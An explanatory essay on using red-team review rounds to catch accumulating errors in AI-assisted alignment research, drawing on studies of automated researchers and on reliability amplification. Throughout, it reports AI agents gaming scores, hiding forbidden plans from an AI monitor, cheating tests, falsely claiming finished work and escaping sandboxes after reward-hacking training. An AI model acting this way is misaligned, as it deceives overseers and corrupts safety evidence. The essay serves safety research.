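# Adversarial red-team rounds for catching drift in iterative AI-assisted safety research

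## Safety research done in rounds by people and AI

AI alignment is the field of research that tries to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend. Much of its output consists of tests of how a model behaves, training methods meant to change that behaviour, and arguments that a given model is safe enough to release. AI systems now do part of this work. Each piece builds on earlier ones, so if reviewers miss an error, all later work may rely on it. One remedy is adversarial review between rounds, in which a separate group of people or AI systems tries to show that a result is wrong before anyone builds on it.

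The automation of AI research in general is already well under way. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying the developer Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that Anthropic had made about as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at the earlier pace, and attributed most of the speed-up to AI. Human researchers still directed the work and mostly used the models as assistants, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon count for more. Outsiders can check only part of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

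### From agent N to agent N+1

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies advanced AI, describe where this could lead. They picture AI development as a sequence of agents, each more capable than the last. (An agent is an AI system that carries out long tasks, such as writing code and running experiments, largely on its own.) Many copies of the current one, agent N, work with human researchers on methods for aligning its successor, agent N+1, and gather evidence on whether the methods worked. The end product is an "overall safety assessment", which estimates a probability:

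P(agent N+1 is not scheming | evidence)

Scheming means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. The estimated probability that an agent is not scheming has to be calibrated, meaning that about 99 in 100 of the agents given a 99% estimate should in fact be free of scheming. If the estimate for agent N+1 is high enough, the developers deploy it, and it joins the workforce that assesses agent N+2.

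The plan is a bootstrap. It needs a trustworthy agent 0 to start from, and each step up in capability must stay small enough that the current agent can do the research needed for its successor. Agent N+1 will do safety research too, so at every step the assessors must also estimate whether anyone will be able to judge that research well enough to assess agent N+2.

The division of labour shifts as N grows. Early on, people set the targets and weigh the evidence, while agents generate test scenarios and tune methods against measures that people designed. Later, the agents propose the measures and write more of the assessment, and the humans' role becomes more like that of a funder reviewing the results of a grant. Bowkis and colleagues set aside deliberate sabotage by the agents and focus on the risk that work done without bad intent could produce a convincing assessment with a serious error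 in it.

Parts of this chain exist already. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment is very unlikely in the company's current models, partly on the basis of experience with earlier Anthropic models. Claude, Anthropic's own model, reviewed the risk assessment, and the report includes that review. On a smaller scale, *ReSI* (2026) describes a loop in which automated experiments produce safety updates for a model and each update must pass the same fixed test. Using the same test keeps the rounds comparable, but any fault in it affects every round.

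### Rounds, reviewers and flaws

A *round* is one cycle of research in which an author produces a design, experiment or argument, reviewers examine it, and the next piece of work builds on it. Many rounds can take place within one generation of agents. The *author* may be a person, an AI system or a mixed team. Mixed teams seem to do best at present. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), which studied how researchers create new benchmarks, found that humans still play a pivotal role, above all in coming up with the idea.

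*Ordinary review* is a general reading for quality by reviewers who have no special duty to find flaws and get no extra reward for finding them. A *red team* is a group of reviewers, human or AI, whose assigned task is to show that the work is wrong. A *red-team round* is the review they carry out after one round of research and before the next may build on it. AI companies mostly use "red teaming" to mean attacking a model rather than reviewing research, for instance by trying to provoke harmful answers. Bowkis and colleagues propose an exercise in which the red team hides errors in a body of papers for others to find, instead of looking for errors itself.

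A *latent flaw* is an error that has survived every review so far. Nobody can count latent flaws directly, and a favourable review is little evidence of how many remain. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) pointed out that a person can usually check an AI reviewer's claim that something specific is missing from a paper, but has no way to confirm that nothing is missing when the AI says the paper looks good. *Planted errors*, which the organisers of a review deliberately put into a work, partly solve this problem. The share of them that reviewers report measures how well the reviewers find errors.

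### Two things called drift

Research, like a model, can drift. It drifts when, over several rounds, a gap grows between what people think it shows and what it actually shows. This can happen even if no AI system changes and every measurement is correct.

A biology example from the same discussion of Carlsmith's essay shows how such a gap opens. Published estimates differ on how long nerve cells take to reabsorb a signalling chemical after releasing it. One method gives roughly 1 millisecond and most others roughly 10. Repeating the 1-millisecond measurement gives the same result, because the measurement is sound. According to the commenter, the researchers who made it relied on an unstated assumption and were timing something else, apparently how fast the chemical clears the space between the cells. Replication would not expose the mistake, and a later study that used the figure as a reabsorption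 time would repeat it.

A model drifts when its values or behaviour shift as developers, or the model itself, modify it. *SAHOO* (2026) formally measures this kind of drift as Δ(θ₀, θₜ), the deviation of the model after t cycles of self-improvement from the starting model, θ₀. It uses the starting model for comparison because changes from one cycle to the next are noisy and can mask slow cumulative movement. Research reviewers can similarly miss gradual drift if they compare each round only with the one before it.

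Here, "drift" on its own means the drift of research. This can also cause drift in models, since research determines how developers train them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, a statement of 31 August 2026, gives an example. As the Japanese trade outlet ITmedia reported in *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘*, the company had frozen changes to its training environments, which are practice tasks with automatic scoring, for about a month in April 2026 and reviewed them all. The review found latent flaws in more than 10% of the environments in use, including broken tasks, wrong settings and scoring that a model could cheat.

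Anthropic then trained a model on 80 real environments that it knew or judged to be open to cheating, known as reward hacking. In simulations, the model tried to break out of its sandbox, attacked internal and outside systems, and altered its own reward function. Before this training, it did nothing comparable. A normal training run involves far less exposure to faulty environments, so the experiment shows the direction of the effect but gives little indication of its usual size. ITmedia adds that Anthropic does not consider reward hacking the only cause of misalignment.

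A survey of self-improving AI, *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), cites evidence of both kinds of drift: measures can lose their validity as systems evolve alongside them, and alignment can shift within a limited number of updates. According to the survey, developers have to recheck the old guarantees once an update changes the mechanism that chooses later updates.

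### Why iteration is a weaker safeguard here

Undetected errors are normal in science, and most fields tolerate them. In the nineteenth century, physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a medium that supposedly carried light waves. As Bowkis and colleagues recount, physicists abandoned it only after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity of 1905. No reviewer had to catch the mistake in advance, because physicists built on the idea, tested it, and revised it when the tests went against it. This process works less well in fields such as psychology, where hypotheses are not as easy to test.

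With advanced AI, running the decisive safety test may cause the accident that the research is meant to prevent. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (Griffin, 2026), a note for colleagues at the same institute, describes a trade-off between direct and safe feedback. Giving a new drug to patients shows directly whether it works, but if it fails, the patient is already dead. An experiment in a petri dish endangers nobody, but its results may not match what happens in a patient. Research that makes AI more capable has good options between these extremes, such as benchmark scores and, eventually, profit, and a failed attempt mostly costs money. Research on whether a superhuman system is safe may have no such options. The direct test is to deploy the system and see what happens. The safe tests are proxies, such as honesty tests in artificial settings or experiments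 on weaker models, and someone has to judge what the results imply. If that judgment is too optimistic, the system could be deployed before any real-world evidence has revealed the error.

In finance before 2008, correction came too late, an example a reader raised in a comment under the online summary of *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. Analysts priced bundles of loans with a formula whose correlations came from a period when house prices had only risen. Each model was correct under those conditions, but the combined position was catastrophically wrong. The analysts' own checks could not show this because all their evidence came from the same conditions.

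Some warnings do come before a catastrophe. In July and August 2026, Anthropic and the UK institute disclosed that Claude models had taken unauthorised actions on real computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations. In the *System Card* (2026) for its next models, Anthropic raised its rating of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing its increased uncertainty after those incidents. Iteration did correct a safety assessment in this case, but the correction came after the systems had acted, which is the order of events that worries Griffin.

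Carlsmith is more hopeful. In his replies under *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, he argues that much alignment research is comparable to biology, physics or computer science, where experiments give rich feedback and people have a decent record of judging results. The rest is harder and looks more like philosophy or futurism. If he is right, ordinary experiments would expose many latent flaws, but the field lacks people with a reason to run them before others build on the results. Red-team rounds would then be more useful because they supply those people.

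A commenter on the summary has a different reason to doubt that errors will mislead people so badly. The commenter expects researchers to know that AI-made results contain mistakes and to trust all of them less, so millions of AI papers might change opinion only as much as thousands of human ones would. The main loss would then be productivity. This seems plausible for readers of papers, but trusting every result less does not show which ones are wrong, and it does not help with a faulty measure once developers have trained a model on it.

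### An invented example in three rounds

Suppose two researchers and several copies of agent N build an honesty test. The test gives a model 500 small tasks in which falsely reporting success would earn a better mark than telling the truth, and it measures how often the model reports truthfully. One agent names the task folder "honesty_test", and the model can read the name. The model reports truthfully in 82% of the tasks. It would do so in 70% if the folder had a neutral name, but nobody runs that version. Ordinary reviewers read the tasks, check the statistics and approve the test.

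The slip is adapted from Bowkis and colleagues, who imagine an agent that names a test file "scheming_test.py". A human researcher is unlikely to do this, so a human reviewer may not look for it. Current models do react to signs of a test. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that in 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, readings of the model's internal states linked its awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made. The share was 35% for the earlier Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how far, or in which direction, this changes behaviour, and the invented test lacks the same estimate. Anthropic acknowledges that such suspicion makes real-world behaviour harder to predict, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking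 behavior* (2026).

In round two, another team wants a training method that makes models more honest. Agent N tries forty variants and keeps the one that scores highest on the test, at 97%. The new model would score 71% if the folder had a neutral name. Nearly all of the gain comes from the model reacting more strongly to the folder's name, which raises the score just as effectively as honesty does. The gap between the reported score and the true one has grown from 12 points to 26. Reviewers examine the training code and correctly find no errors. They don't re-examine the test because it has already passed review.

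In August 2026, researchers at Anthropic gave AI agents a real task of this type, which was to devise training methods against known failures. Success was measured on public benchmarks, including one for deception called MASK. The researchers consider such work comparatively safe to automate because an objective benchmark replaces fallible human judgement. The benchmark shows which method scores higher, but whether a higher score means less deception elsewhere is still a matter of judgement. Bowkis and colleagues count such judgements among the *hard-to-supervise tasks*, which lack clear criteria of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed.

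In round three, agent N and its human colleagues write the safety argument for agent N+1, which has gone through the new training. In one step, they argue that the method raises honesty to 97%, so the developers can rely on the agent's own reports about its work and monitor it less closely. This step cites the paper on the method, which cites the test. To find the flaw, a reviewer would have to follow both citations, open the original files and question a folder's name. The developers deploy agent N+1, and its reports become part of the evidence on agent N+2. Agent N+1 has drifted too, because its training taught it to behave differently when it recognises a test.

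Red-team rounds would take place between the research rounds, before anyone trains on the test, before the safety argument cites the method, and before deployment. The same flaw takes more work to repair at each later point. After round one, a red team with access to the files could rename the folder, rerun the 500 tasks and report a 12-point drop, and the author could fix the test in an afternoon. After round two, the author would also have to repeat the forty training runs. After round three, the developers would have to trace every claim that depends on the 97% figure and decide how closely to monitor agent N+1 without it. If the first check comes after deployment, agent N+1 has already been working under light supervision, and someone must recheck whatever it reported about agent N+2.

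## Why ordinary review misses flaws in AI-written safety research

The reviewers in the invented example did their checks properly and still approved a test that measured the wrong thing. Doing the same checks more carefully would not have helped much. How easily reviewers catch a flaw depends on the kind of task it arose in and on whether a person or an AI system introduced it.

### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

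Bowkis and colleagues place research tasks on a scale from crisp to fuzzy, an idea they take from the alignment researcher Jan Leike. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on whether a piece of work meets them. A fuzzy task, such as deciding what a paper's results imply, has no such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the quality of the work.

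Ordinary review struggles with hard-to-supervise tasks. Adding reviewers helps little, because they err in the same direction and their errors do not cancel out. Fuzzy criteria do little harm by themselves. People can tell at a glance whether a photograph contains a bus, even though nobody can write down exact rules for it.

Many research tasks that look well defined require judgment calls. An agent that stress-tests a model has to choose which behaviours to look for, how to build the scenario, how to read an ambiguous transcript and how to present the results. If it chooses badly, the code still runs and the statistics still add up. Ordinary reviewers can confirm both, and may believe they have checked the whole study.

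### Five reasons to expect harder errors

Human researchers also make mistakes on fuzzy tasks, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why AI authors' mistakes will be harder for reviewers to spot.

One reason is that training optimises models for approval. Developers train models partly on human ratings, and raters can only mark down the errors they notice. Suppose a model's drafts contain 50 flaws that raters would notice and 50 that they would not. Training could remove all the noticeable ones and leave the rest. The drafts would be better than before, but a reviewer with the same habits as the raters would find nothing wrong with them. Human authors want approval too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect training to make AI authors seek it more strongly. They infer this from how training works and offer no measurement.

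AI authors also make unfamiliar kinds of mistakes, such as giving a test file a telltale name. Their writing style could cause a less obvious problem. Researchers have found that models can recognise who wrote a text from subtle clues, so a model under test might be able to tell from an agent's style that it is reading an evaluation. A human reviewer would not think to check for that. This effect on safety tests is a conjecture.

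Then there is correlation. Copies of one model share weights, training data and a training process, so their errors are likely to coincide. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each offer evidence that agent N+1 is not scheming, and that all assume the same theory of how models behave. Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Start with even odds of scheming, and let each paper double the odds against it. If the papers are independent, the odds against scheming become 2¹⁰ to 1, or 1,024 to 1, and the probability of scheming falls to about 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case the papers are worthless. The probability of scheming is then

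0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.5 ≈ 0.05

or about fifty times higher. All ten papers could deserve to pass review, because the mistake comes in when someone adds them up. Agents in real runs do tend to converge on the same methods, though this does not show how often their errors coincide.

The volume of AI output, which is already easy to observe, makes this worse. Agents write more than people do, so there are more errors in total, and reviewers who are pressed for time catch fewer of them. More output also leaves more room for hidden links like the shared theory. Assessors could ask an agent to pick out the few papers that matter most, but they would then have to trust its choice.

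The last reason is a prediction about future systems, which may write arguments that people cannot follow. A method for aligning a superhuman system might rely on concepts with no human equivalent, or on rules of thumb that a model has drawn from more data than anyone could read. Reviewers could not find an error in such an argument however long they looked.

AI authors make errors today. Bowkis and colleagues cite convincing but false mathematical proofs and reports that oversell unfinished work. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. Bowkis and colleagues accept that many such errors are fairly easy to catch now, but they expect this to change as agents take on work that is harder to verify.

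### Automated researchers with a score to raise

Anthropic has twice set AI agents to work on alignment problems with a numerical measure of success, which is where review should be easiest. Wen, Qiu and colleagues described the earlier experiment, of April 2026, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for ways to train a strong model when the only available teacher is a weaker one. The weak teacher stands in for people who have to supervise an AI smarter than themselves. The measure was the "performance gap recovered":

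PGR = (S − W) / (C − W)

Here W is the weak teacher's score on a test, C is the strong model's score after training on correct answers, and S is its score after training with the method under study. A PGR of 0 means the strong model did no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means it did as well as it does when trained on correct answers.

Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached a score of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, working a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000.

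They also found four ways to raise the score without solving the problem. On maths questions, an agent noticed that the most common answer was usually correct and had the strong model choose that answer and ignore the teacher. On coding questions, agents ran the program instead of having the model judge whether it worked. Some tried many random seeds (the arbitrary starting numbers of a training run) and kept the one that happened to score highest. Others worked out hidden answers by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose.

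The researchers had worked hard to make the tasks difficult to cheat on, but they predicted none of these tricks. When they patched the set-up, the agents found new ones. This is good evidence for the claim about unfamiliar mistakes, although each trick is easy to understand once pointed out. The researchers had also set aside harder questions to test whether a method generalised. This standard precaution would not have exposed every trick, because methods that exploited patterns in the maths and coding data also scored well on those questions. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the experiment, reports that the team detected and disqualified the entries that gamed the maths and coding tasks.

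The best legitimate method, which the agents had developed on chat data, recovered 0.94 of the gap in maths and 0.47 in coding. Another leading method worked in maths but worsened results in coding. When the team tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's training system, the gain was too small to distinguish from noise, which Wen and colleagues attributed to the limits of a brief trial. The 0.97 figure therefore describes results for two small models on one dataset, and it falls well short of showing that the problem of supervising smarter systems is nearly solved.

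The researchers could still follow the agents' ideas and check them in far less time than it would have taken to invent them. But the researchers expect that if agents optimise only for outcomes, they will eventually produce ideas that are hard to verify.

The August 2026 experiment, reported in Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had stricter checks. It covered ten known alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and leaks of private information, in models of roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. Before each training run, an agent had to write a short paper on its method, and it could not change the paper once the results were in. One AI monitor searched the code for banned shortcuts, and another compared the code with the paper. A separate program then scored the trained model on three to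 five benchmarks. The researchers also tested leading methods on a benchmark the agents had never seen, in simulated conversations, and on larger models.

For all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on the unseen benchmark. Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect safety score, depending on the failure. Proposals from 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each, did worse. The comparison favors the agents, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while each agent score is the best of about 150 attempts.

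Claude Opus 4.8 later scanned the records of all 1,601 methods and confirmed cheating in 39. In 26 of those cases, an agent reran the same method in the hope of a luckier score. In eight, an agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the AI reviewer. None of the methods that the researchers reported as winners came from cheating. The scan could use the agents' written reasoning, where agents still tend to reveal what they are doing. Nobody planted any cheating, so the scan gives no detection rate (the share of known errors that a reviewer reports), and how much it missed is unknown.

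A more ordinary weakness appears in the appendix. The agents' methods had to leave general abilities intact, and Anthropic writes in its summary that the fixes worked "without degrading capabilities". But on a test of following exact instructions, scores fell for all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Any single drop could be noise, but drops in all ten are hard to explain that way, even though the tests shared their questions and some of the starting models. All ten methods still passed the check because, with only 200 questions, it could reject a method only if the score dropped by more than about 11 to 13 points. Chen and colleagues explain this openly and say that the check rules out a collapse but cannot certify that abilities are unchanged. Someone who read only the summary would have no reason to suspect that scores had fallen.

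### A run that looked fine to an expert

In both Anthropic experiments, the researchers looked for cheating. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three cases, including one at Arcadia Impact, an AI safety research organisation, where a researcher who knew the task well judged a run without that kind of search.

In each run, four to six Claude agents compete on a leaderboard for the best score on a hidden test, producing a couple of hundred submissions in about 16 hours. In this case, they had to teach a model invented groups of concepts, for instance that red, dog and triangle belong together, so that it could fill in a missing member. Scores rose steadily, and the researcher reported that all the agents had stayed focused and done valuable work.

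The team also ran check-ins, in which it copied an agent's conversation partway through and asked the copy what its goal was and whether it would act differently without the competition. A judge model then rated how well the agent's aims and behaviour matched what the researcher wanted. Where the ratings dropped, the team found three lapses. One agent had abandoned its own work to copy a rival. Another had given up on the public test and was tuning its work directly to the hidden one. A third had decided that the scores were mostly noise and made more than ten near-identical submissions in a row, knowing that only its best score would count.

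None of this spoiled the overall result, and the evidence comes from one run and one researcher. Check-ins are self-reports, and a question about competition may prompt an agent to talk about competition. The repeated submissions, though, were visible in the record. Arcadia's explanation is that researchers who already have an impression of a run ask their AI tools to search the logs for what they expect to find. If that is right, expertise may not protect a reviewer, since experts form such impressions too.

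The opposite mistake occurred in Arcadia's least successful task, in which agents had to write a blog post arguing that AI safety researchers have absorbed their opinions from Claude. AI judges scored the post inconsistently, giving the same content 5.75 once and 3.0 another time. The agents noticed this and resubmitted the same text in the hope of a lucky score. After about 150 submissions, the post had barely changed, and requests to try something new made almost no difference. When the team repeated the run, the researcher dismissed it entirely, although check-ins found stretches of real work. In one, an agent restarted with a clean memory and began gathering data from a forum, but it went back to trying for a higher score when it lost first place.

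This is the closest any of these runs comes to showing optimisation for approval, in this case from AI judges rather than human ones. Arcadia acknowledges that the task may have encouraged it by fixing the conclusion in advance and asking for arguments on only one side.

In Arcadia's best run, the agents had to give a model a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off) that would survive further training. They hit the maximum score at once, which made the score useless, so they devised harder tests of their own and reached a correct and useful result. But their reports became very hard to read. One title from late in the run ends "completes the keying x meta 2x2 to isolate meta's generalization contribution". This is far from an argument beyond human understanding, and a patient reader could probably decode it, but few readers will be patient with hundreds of submissions.

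### Four attempts at a whole paper

In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) asked AI agents to turn four machine-learning ideas into finished papers with little human help. Three attempts failed. The agents ran on 2025 models, chiefly Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, so the failure rate is weak evidence about current systems. The six kinds of failure that Trehan and Chopra list are more informative: falling back on outdated tools from the training data, "implementation drift", losing track of earlier decisions, announcing success despite obvious failure, lacking practical knowledge of the field, and designing weak experiments.

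Implementation drift occurs when an agent hits a technical obstacle and swaps the planned method for a simpler one that superficially resembles it. Unlike the drift described so far, it happens within a single round. In one attempt, the plan was to combine a learned model of an unpredictable world with a planner that searches a tree of possible futures. The first version completed less than 1% of its training steps in an hour and kept hitting time limits. The coding agent then dropped the tree search and wrote a more standard algorithm, but the method was still called "Stochastic-DTS" (DTS stands for differentiable tree search).

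Another agent in the pipeline, assigned to evaluate the experiment, caught the substitution and called the name a misnomer. Without that check, the paper could have been published as evidence about tree search, and later work that cited it would have drifted in the wider sense. The experiment was also uninformative because the test environment was so easy that both the new method and the one it was compared with avoided nearly every disaster.

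Trehan and Chopra traced many of the false announcements of success to evaluating agents that read the coding agent's reports on its experiments without examining the raw logs. Ordinary reviewers who see only the finished paper are in much the same position.

The fourth attempt produced "The Consistency Confound", a paper on why one way of detecting jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training) fails. Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required AI systems as first authors, accepted it as one of 48 papers out of 254 valid submissions, and it passed a code audit. The human reviewer and two AI reviewers each gave it 4, a borderline accept, though both AI reviewers objected that it tested only a single or non-standard variant of the detection method. A third AI reviewer gave it 6, a strong accept, and found no significant weaknesses.

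Passing both kinds of review does not show whether the paper is sound, because nobody knows how many errors it contained. The reviewers also did not see what the agents would have submitted alone. At one stage the experiment produced degenerate output, which no agent flagged until a person intervened. People later helped tone down exaggerated claims in the text.

### The case for trusting review

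In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith accepts that evaluation can fail in these ways but thinks people can judge much of alignment research well. He sorts research by how people can check it. In "number-go-up" work, they check whether a clear metric improved. In "normal science", they check whether an experiment was well run and whether a hypothesis fits the data and predicts new results. In "conceptual research", experiments and formal proofs don't help much, so people have to think and argue. Relativity counts as normal science here, despite its conceptual leap, because physicists could check its mathematics and test its predictions.

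Carlsmith counts experimental alignment research as normal science. He sees an advantage over neuroscience, since researchers can inspect every part of a model and run experiments at computer speed. He adds that companies must solve similar evaluation problems to automate biology or product design, so he expects plenty of money to go into solving them, though it may come too late to help with alignment.

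He also separates judging an output from judging the process behind it. A reader can judge a string theory textbook by working through its claims, or by relying on the reputation of the professors who wrote it and on peer review. Most real evaluation mixes the two. An employer's code review may catch innocent bugs but miss deliberate ones, and that can be enough if the employer has good reason to think the programmer is not hiding any. People usually have good reason to trust a colleague's effort but less reason to trust an AI system's, so the AI's output needs closer checking.

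An AI's behaviour on easier problems can provide evidence about how it reaches its answers. If people can check physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not 3, they can train a model on level 1 and see whether it does well on level 2. Success on level 2 is some evidence that it would also do well on level 3. Bowkis and colleagues object that nobody can directly measure whether the skill carries over to a task that nobody can evaluate. A model that had learned to give convincing answers might do well as long as those answers were also correct, then fail unnoticed when they were not.

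The real runs give Carlsmith some support. Anthropic's researchers understood the tricks in the April experiment and ruled them out, and they found the limits of the winning methods by trying them elsewhere. At Arcadia, a run produced good output, but questions about its process exposed lapses the researcher had missed. Both cases depended on someone doing more than an ordinary reviewer does. Experimental evidence also helps a reviewer only if it comes from the experiment described in the paper, as the tree-search attempt illustrates.

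### Which research each argument covers

Carlsmith is optimistic about claims that people can test or prove before anyone has to rely on them. For example, researchers can check whether a training method lowers a deception score, and whether the drop persists in a larger model that is safe to test. His argument also covers only research at the level of the best human experts, so it doesn't extend to reasoning that humans can't understand.

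Bowkis and colleagues' worry is strongest for the judgements that turn such results into a safety assessment. Someone has to decide whether the score tracks honesty in real use, whether evidence from weak models applies to a much stronger one, and how far ten encouraging papers depend on each other. Carlsmith largely agrees here, describing a safety argument as at least partly conceptual because someone has to combine many kinds of evidence into one estimate of risk.

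They differ most over how much of this judgement people can turn into experiments in time. Some of it is easy to convert. In the invented example, a simple rerun would have exposed the folder name that every ordinary reviewer missed. It is harder to test whether agent N+1 would stay honest with real power and little supervision, since the direct test is deployment itself. For questions like that, Carlsmith suggests studying the reviewers by planting subtle mistakes in conceptual arguments, finding people who cannot spot them, and measuring whether help from AI improves their judgement.

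## How missed flaws build up from one round to the next

A later review may catch a flaw that an earlier one missed, but the authors add new flaws in the meantime. The number of undetected flaws grows, shrinks or levels off depending on how fast each happens. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano studied a closely related problem in 2016 under the name *reliability amplification*.

### Reliability amplification

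Christiano wanted to build a capable AI system out of weaker ones. Many copies of a weak agent divide up a hard problem, and developers train a single new agent to imitate the whole group. Copies of the new agent then form the next group. Each step adds capability, but it can also multiply errors. Suppose ten agents make one decision each, every decision has a 1% chance of being bad, and a single bad decision ruins the group's answer. The group then fails with probability

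1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.10

If the new agent is as unreliable as the group it imitates, a group of ten such agents fails about 63% of the time, and the next group almost always fails. A very low starting rate only delays this. If agents start with one bad decision in a million, the failure rate still passes 60% at the sixth step.

Christiano was worried about an agent that stops cooperating with the people it works for. Honest research errors multiply in the same way when a conclusion depends on every step before it, as the safety argument in the folder-name example did. They do less damage when a conclusion has several independent lines of support.

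Christiano's remedy is to put a checking step between the steps that add capability. In its simplest form, three agents discuss a question and each propose an answer. All three then vote for every answer they approve of, and the group adopts one of the answers with the most votes. If each agent fails independently 1% of the time, two or more fail in about 3 cases in 10,000. Exactly one fails in about 3 cases in 100, and the outcome depends on whether the other two can tell the good proposals from the bad one. The error rate falls from 1% to 0.03% if they always can, but stays at about 1% if they can only guess.

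Checking has a price, because agents that spend time criticising each other have less time for the problem itself. Suppose a capability step raises capability by Δ′ and makes failures R′ times as common, while a checking step lowers capability by Δ and makes failures R times rarer. Some mix of the two steps then improves both capability and reliability if

Δ′ / log R′ > Δ / log R

The condition uses logarithms because failure rates multiply from step to step, while capability adds up. If a capability step makes errors ten times as common and each check cuts them to a third, it takes about 2.1 checks to cancel the increase. The plan then works only if each check loses less than about 48% of the capability that the step gained. In a research programme, checking mostly takes labour and causes delay. Christiano thought it plausible that some procedure would meet the condition, but he was far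 from sure.

The scheme also assumes that good agents can agree. Suppose a question has 99 good answers and one bad one, and each agent picks one at random. If agents cannot recognise good answers that differ from their own, voting cannot bring the error rate below 1%. Reviewers could have the same problem, because many questions in safety research have several defensible answers.

The group's members also need roughly balanced abilities. Christiano gives the example of two humans grouped with a malicious superintelligence. The superintelligence would have far too much influence on the result even if it never won a vote outright. Where nobody means harm, the nearest equivalent is an author who is much better than the reviewers at arguing a case, including a mistaken one.

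Voting corrects errors only if the agents fail at different times. In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano distinguishes chance failures from situations that make an agent fail consistently. A large group can outvote one member who fails by chance, but a misleading argument that would persuade one copy of a person would also persuade ten copies. He suggests splitting a question into pieces too simple to contain such an argument and giving each agent only one piece. Some abilities would be lost, since a translator who never sees a whole sentence translates badly. Research reviewers who each see only one piece could similarly miss flaws in how the pieces fit together.

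Engineers ran into this problem decades ago. Airbus flight-control systems run separately designed programs side by side and have a very good safety record, but experiments have repeatedly shown that engineers cannot assume such programs fail independently. If each of two programs fails once in 1,000 uses, both may fail on the same use far more often than once in a million.

### A simple model of latent flaws

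A small model shows how much independence matters over many rounds. It is an illustration, and its numbers are invented. In each round, the authors add *a* new flaws to a body of work. Reviewers then read all of it, old and new, and catch a share *d* of the flaws present, which the authors fix. If L flaws were latent before the round, the number afterwards is

(L + a)(1 − d)

This stops changing when

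L = a(1 − d) / d

If each round adds three flaws and ordinary reviewers catch 30% of the flaws present, the number of latent flaws settles at seven. From then on, the work contains ten flaws before each review, seven old and three new, and the reviewers catch three. A project that starts with no flaws already has 5.8 after five rounds.

Adding a red team that catches half of what the ordinary reviewers miss brings the combined catch rate to 65%, and the number of latent flaws settles at about 1.6. If the red team shares the ordinary reviewers' blind spots, it might catch only a fifth of what they miss. The combined rate is then 44%, and the number of latent flaws settles at about 3.8. A red team with shared blind spots may be as skilled and hardworking as one without them, but it spends much of its effort looking where the reviewers have already looked.

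Once the numbers have settled, reviewers find three flaws per round in all of these cases, because they cannot keep finding more flaws than the authors add. A manager who sees three findings per round therefore cannot tell from that count whether 1.6 flaws remain or 7, but can find out by planting errors.

In the model, authors fix every flaw that reviewers find, but evidence suggests that AI authors don't always do so. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran eight combinations of AI model and agent software on 100 research tasks, most of them based on recent papers in seven scientific fields. Another AI agent then searched the 800 runs for 45 kinds of failure, using the code, data and logs as well as the final reports. The most common failure, found in 82.5% of runs, was that an agent identified a serious flaw in its own work but delivered the conclusion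 unchanged.

In one run, an agent compared a simple method with a neural network for forecasting a building's heating and cooling needs. Its self-review noted that the network was almost certainly broken, which made the main result "uninterpretable". The abstract still opened with the simple method's 22.4% advantage. Anyone who built on the abstract alone would have relied on a claim the agent had already rejected. In the model, if authors fixed only half of the flaws that ordinary reviewers found, the number of latent flaws would settle at 17 instead of 7.

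These rates come from an AI judge whose labels matched human experts' labels in 92% of cases on a sample of 50 runs. Fei and colleagues do not report how well it did on each kind of failure. The agents also reviewed their own work, and nothing stopped them from submitting a flawed report. An outside reviewer with the power to delay the work could do much better.

The model also assumes that reviewers reread old work as carefully as new work. If they check only new work, a flaw they miss once is never caught. At a 30% detection rate, they would miss 2.1 flaws per round, leaving 42 after 20 rounds, and the total would keep growing. Even with the independent red team, 21 would remain after 20 rounds.

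Reviewers can easily overlook old premises. In another run that Fei and colleagues describe, an agent took its central claim from an earlier paper. In its self-review, the agent asked for more evidence about one consequence of the claim but never questioned the claim itself. The run received full marks because its conclusion matched the published one. A red team that treats approved work as settled would repeat this omission in every round.

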